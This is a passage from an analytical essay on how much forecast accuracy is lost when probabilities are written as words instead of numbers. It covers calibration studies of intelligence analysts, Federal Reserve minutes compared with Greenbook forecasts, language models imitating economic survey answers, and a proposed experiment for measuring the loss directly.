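For most authors, rounding to seven well-defined terms loses very little accuracy. It made the average score less than 1% worse, or roughly 0.001 on a score of 0.153. By comparison, a single reader with typical errors of 15 to 20 percentage points adds 0.02 to 0.04. But the researchers assumed that every reader would convert each term to the middle of the correct range, so their test measures the accuracy lost when an author chooses a word, but not the accuracy lost when readers misunderstand it. With ordinary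 prose, the second loss is probably much larger.

### Are numbers false precision?

Many analysts object that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, warned that numerical probabilities may convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". He asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance except greater conviction, since both come from the analyst's gut feeling. The US National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The economist John Maynard Keynes had made a more fundamental objection in 1937, writing that for some matters there is no scientific basis for calculating any probability.

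An analyst who would have written "likely" may, when asked for a number, choose 85% when the evidence supports 65%. If analysts are generally overconfident, vague words would protect their readers from some of that overconfidence.

Friedman and colleagues could test these objections. If the differences between forecasts in the same category were arbitrary, rounding them away would not affect accuracy, and if they mostly reflected overconfidence, rounding would improve it. Instead, rounding usually made the forecasts less accurate. The researchers found similar results when they separated the forecasts by how far ahead they looked, so the loss was not just due to questions that had become easy because they were about to close. The loss also did not come from a few regions or topics.

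Lowenthal's point still holds for a single forecast by an ordinary analyst. If 70% is the well-calibrated answer and the analyst says 60%, the expected loss is 0.01, too small to notice on one question. The tiny loss from rounding to the official terms also suggests that seven categories are enough for most people. But this supports using words with fixed numerical meanings, which few essayists do, and doesn't justify leaving readers to decide whether "a fair chance" means 30% or 70%.

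The test doesn't address other parts of the objection. None of its participants forecast in words. Friedman and colleagues reply that an analyst has to place a judgment on the probability scale before choosing the right official term. That is reasonable for someone following official guidelines, but an essayist may write "likely" without thinking about the scale. The participants were also volunteers, and they made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. These results therefore can't show whether an expert's 60% chance of a war within ten years is any more informative than "quite possible".

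The researchers also did not test how decision-makers react to numerical forecasts. A minister may trust "70%" more than the evidence justifies, even if the forecaster is well calibrated. The forecaster can reduce this risk by stating how strong the evidence is or by giving a range. Friedman and colleagues recommend adding numbers to prose, so the forecast can still explain the evidence.

### Why calibration scores from different studies can't be subtracted

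Another way to estimate the loss is to compare the calibration of extracted forecasts with that of experts who gave numbers. Stastny and Lehner collected the figures for this comparison, taking those for numerical forecasts from Tetlock's long study of political experts and two Canadian studies (Mandel, Barnes and Hannigan, 2009; Mandel and Barnes, 2014). The 2014 study covered two teams in Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which informs government leaders about the Middle East and Africa, according to *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014).

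| Forecasts | Source of the probabilities | Calibration index |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen mostly commercial documents | Imputed by readers | 0.018 |
| 41 classified intelligence reports | Imputed by readers | 0.097 |
| Tetlock's political experts | Experts' own numbers | 0.025 |
| Mandel, Barnes and Hannigan (2009) | Analysts' own numbers | 0.014 |
| Mandel and Barnes (2014) | Analysts' own numbers | 0.016 |

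The two imputed figures differ from each other far more than the better one differs from any of the numerical figures. The group averages, 0.018 for the numerical figures and 0.058 for the imputed ones, are therefore weak evidence that extraction roughly triples the index. The forecasts extracted from the fourteen documents even look better calibrated than those of Tetlock's experts.

The classified reports' high index is at least partly due to the questions. On the same questions, the prediction market's prices, which no reader had to interpret, had an index of 0.047, making them about three times as badly calibrated as the Canadian analysts' forecasts. The market's traders were also different people from the reports' writers and had newer information, so the remaining gap of 0.050 between the reports and the market isn't a clean measure of extraction loss either.

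A forecaster's calibration index can change with the questions even if the forecaster's habits stay the same. Suppose someone is perfectly calibrated on easy questions and 20 percentage points too high on hard ones. Their index is 0.4 × 0.2², or 0.016, if 60% of the questions are easy, and 0.04 if all of them are hard.

Small samples raise the index too. The fourteen-document study had 187 forecasts and ten probability levels. With those numbers, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average index of about 0.009 by chance, half of the reported 0.018. With ten times as many forecasts, chance would add only about 0.001. The index also squares every gap, so it doesn't distinguish forecasts that are too cautious from those that are too bold. The classified reports greatly overestimated how much would happen, while the Canadian analysts tended to be underconfident. Mandel notes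 that their underconfidence was stronger on matters more important to policy.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warned about "apple-orange comparisons" even between two sets of numerical forecasts. Tetlock's experts often forecast five or more years ahead and were promised anonymity. In the 2014 Canadian study, 96% of the forecasts were for less than a year ahead, and 59% for less than six months. The Canadian analysts also had to answer to others for their judgments, which can make people more careful. Over half of their forecasts earned a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, meaning they were right and within about 10 percentage points of certainty.

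Subject experts classified 55% of the Canadian questions as "harder", but Tetlock and Mellers ask what they were harder than. The experts rated the questions afterward, when a question can look easier than it was. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of whether Chinese and Japanese forces would clash fatally in the East China Sea by a certain date. If no clash occurs, the question looks easy, although one reckless junior officer could have caused one. Someone who put the chance at 20% might have judged the danger better than someone who put it at 1%.

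A more informative comparison is with the best teams in the IARPA tournament, which had Brier scores similar to those of the Canadian analysts over similar periods. But the questions still differed. To measure what is lost by extracting forecasts from prose, researchers need both prose and numerical forecasts about the same events, preferably from the same people.

### Prose and numbers from the Federal Reserve

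The closest existing pairs of text and numerical forecasts come from economics. Before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, the Federal Reserve's staff give the committee a document called the Greenbook, which includes numerical forecasts of economic growth. The Fed publishes the minutes of the meeting after three weeks but keeps the Greenbook confidential for about five years. Someone can therefore estimate the staff's numbers from the minutes and check the estimates against the Greenbook when it is released.

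In *Evaluating qualitative forecasts*, Stekler and Symington (2016) converted the minutes of 40 meetings from 2006 to 2010 into growth rates. They scored the passages on the current economy and the outlook, which contained few or no figures, by how often certain words appeared. They assigned annual growth of 4.0% to passages at the "strong" or "robust" level, 2.8% to "modest", 1.5% to "mixed", 0.3% to "sluggish" and −1.0% to "recession".

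*Eliciting GDP Forecasts from the FOMC's Minutes Around the Financial Crisis* (Ericsson, 2015) compared the results with the Greenbooks for 2006 to 2009. *Predicting Fed Forecasts* (Ericsson, 2016) added the 2010 Greenbooks, which were still confidential when Stekler and Symington scored the minutes. The table gives the root mean squared difference between the forecasts derived from the minutes and those in the Greenbooks, in percentage points of annual growth.

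| Meetings | Current quarter | Next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2009, all | 1.69 | 1.09 |
| 2006–2009, without three crisis meetings | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 2010 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

At the three crisis meetings, in December 2008 and in January and March 2009, the staff's forecasts for the current quarter were −4.7%, −5.6% and −6.5%. Stekler and Symington's scale stopped at −1.0%, so their method did worst during the crisis, when accurate forecasts mattered most. The scale put "contraction" and "sharp and widespread decline" in the same lowest category, much as a scale of probability words might use one term for everything below 20%.

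Outside the crisis, an error of less than one point is good for a method that only counts words. The 2010 result is the fairest test because the forecasts were still secret, so nobody could have adjusted the scale to fit them. But it is also an easy test, because all the estimates from the 2010 minutes were between 2.1% and 3.4%. An analyst who ignored the minutes and always wrote 2.75% would have been within 0.65 points of every estimate. Eight meetings are also too few to show that the word counts tracked changes during the year.

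The earlier noise calculation, applied to growth rates instead of probabilities, shows roughly how much the extraction mattered. Excluding the crisis meetings, the estimates for the current quarter from 2006 to 2009 missed actual growth by 2.01 points, or 4.06 when squared. Their squared difference from the Greenbook was 0.91. If the extraction errors were unrelated to the staff's own errors, they accounted for about 22% of the total squared error and the staff's forecasts for the rest. The two kinds of error may be related, so the 22% is only illustrative.

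The measured error also depends on which outcome data are used. Ericsson found that the estimates for the current quarter were too high by an average of only 0.17 points when compared with growth as the government reported it about 90 days after each quarter, a difference that could easily be chance. Compared with later, revised figures, the estimates were too high by an average of 1.23 points. The government had revised growth in the first quarter of 2008 down by 3.7 points. Even forecasts of a precise economic statistic need a resolution rule that states which release counts.

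An accurately extracted forecast can still be wrong. Stekler and Symington concluded that the Federal Open Market Committee neither predicted the Great Recession nor recognized it quickly, so even a perfect reading of the committee's minutes would have reproduced its mistake.

These pairs are still an imperfect comparison. The staff produced the numbers, but the minutes also describe committee members' views, and the numbers are growth forecasts, not probabilities. The minutes are also much easier to score than a magazine essay because their vocabulary is formal and repetitive.

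Sharpe, Sinha and Hollrah (2022), in *The Power of Narrative Sentiment in Economic Forecasts*, studied text and numbers that were more closely matched, because the same staff wrote both for the Greenbook during the same two weeks. They measured the tone of the text in documents from 1970 to 2009 using lists of 231 positive and 102 negative words. They built the lists from a general psychology dictionary, removing words with a special meaning in this setting, such as "fed", which the dictionary counts as negative because people say they are "fed up".

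The tone of the Fed staff's text mostly agreed with their numerical forecasts, but it also contained information the forecasts lacked. When the text was more optimistic, growth tended to be higher and unemployment lower than the staff had forecast, up to a year ahead. The tone didn't clearly indicate whether inflation would be above or below the forecast. It was most useful when the staff expected below-average growth, and it was better at signaling unusually bad outcomes than unusually good ones. It also predicted errors in private economists' forecasts, so the result isn't just a peculiarity of how the Fed produces its numbers. The staff usually finished the text a day or two after the numbers, but Sharpe and colleagues found little evidence that slow updating of the numbers explained the result.

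This is evidence that numbers don't always contain everything in the prose. But these numbers were single best guesses. An economist who expects 2% growth but is worried about a recession can't express that worry in the figure "2%", so it ends up in the text. A survey that also asked for the probability of a recession might have captured it. Because asking experts for one number can lose information too, asking them for the probabilities of several outcomes is a better standard for judging extraction.

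### Expectations that models form from news

In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, read news articles and answer economic survey questions about 14 variables. For 13 of them, the model's expectations correlated with those in surveys of people about as well as in an earlier study by Bybee. The exception was the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, which the model predicted would rise during the 2008 financial crisis, while professional forecasters predicted a fall. The model's explanation relied on investors' flight to safety and left out the central bank's rate cuts.

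Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, tried to predict individual executives' answers. They had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officer of a particular company on a particular date and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They matched 6,075 of these ratings with the executives' own answers from 2002 to 2025. The averages were fairly close, at 56.6 for the model and 60.1 for the executives.

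The model's ratings had about 75% of the spread of the executives' own ratings in the same quarter. The figure was only 26% for executives who had never answered before, but 90% when the model could see a person's earlier answers, which were the most useful information the researchers supplied. If an executive is 20 points more optimistic than average, a model with 26% of the spread will typically place that person no more than about 5 points above average. This compression would be a serious problem for anyone extracting individual experts' forecasts, because it makes bold and cautious authors look more alike. The improvement from earlier answers suggests giving a model several texts by the same author.

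Graham and colleagues state that they were predicting what executives would say, not what the economy would do. A model can match a survey closely and still forecast the economy badly. Suppose forecasters expect 2% growth and the economy then shrinks by 3%. A model that also predicted 2% growth matches the survey perfectly but is wrong by 5 points, while one that correctly predicted the contraction matches the survey badly. Correlation is an even weaker test, because a model whose answers are always 2 points above the survey's can still correlate perfectly with it.

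A researcher who wants to know what experts believe should compare the model's estimates with the experts' own answers, while one who wants to forecast the economy should compare them with what happened. Neither of these studies measures how much information is lost by reading experts' prose instead of asking them for numbers, because the models were given news or company information, not essays by the people who answered the surveys.

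### The missing experiment

Measuring the loss directly would require the same experts to write essays and give probabilities on the same questions. A random half would write the essay first, and the rest would give the probability first. The organizers would keep the probabilities sealed and remove any that appeared in the essays. Readers and language models would then infer the experts' probabilities from the essays before the outcomes were known, without seeing the experts' names, the sealed probabilities or the order of the tasks.

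The order in which experts give a number and write an essay matters because each task can affect the other. An expert who gives the number first may then write an unusually clear essay, which would make extraction look easier than it is. An expert who writes the essay first may give a more extreme number after arguing for a position, or a more moderate one after noticing a weakness in the argument. If essays written after the number are easier to interpret correctly, authors could improve their ordinary prose by privately choosing a probability before writing.

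With a few additions, the experiment could separate the four losses:

- Each expert would also choose one of the seven official terms for every question. The gap between its midpoint and the expert's number is the rounding loss.
- One group of readers would see the exact questions, so any further gap would come mainly from misreading.
- A second group would extract events from the essays without seeing the questions. Experts would then give probabilities for the extracted events, which would show how often the coders had changed the meaning.
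- The experts would give numbers for a long list of questions but choose which ones to write about. Their answers to the others would show what they leave unpublished.

A separate group would give personal probabilities, to measure imputation bias without the problem that affected the prediction-market study.

Mandel proposed a trial in which some analysts would use the official terms and others would use numbers. The researchers could translate the terms into numbers by asking the analysts what they meant, asking readers what they understood, or using the official midpoints. Comparing these translations would be informative, since the first two would differ only because of misunderstanding. But the words and numbers would come from different analysts, and none of them would be writing freely.

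The experiment can be much smaller if the same experts supply both the text and the numbers. If a reader's estimate is typically 20 percentage points away from the expert's own number, and the experts' Brier scores average about 0.15, roughly 270 independent pairs would measure the loss with a standard error of 0.01. With separate groups of experts, and scores as variable as those in Mandel's reanalysis, the same precision would take about 1,300 forecasts in each group. The pairs would have to cover many questions, because all forecasts on one question are scored against the same outcome.

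Before the outcomes are known, the researchers could measure how badly readers misunderstand authors by squaring the gap between each imputed probability and the sealed one. If the expert is well calibrated, this squared gap equals the expected loss in Brier score. The outcomes would later show whether that assumption was reasonable.

Existing data could provide a cheap first estimate of the loss. Forecasting tournaments have collected tens of thousands of written explanations alongside their authors' probabilities, and a researcher could remove the numbers and ask readers to infer them from the text. This would probably overstate the loss for essays, because tournament forecasters had already typed the probability in a separate box and had little reason to repeat it in words.
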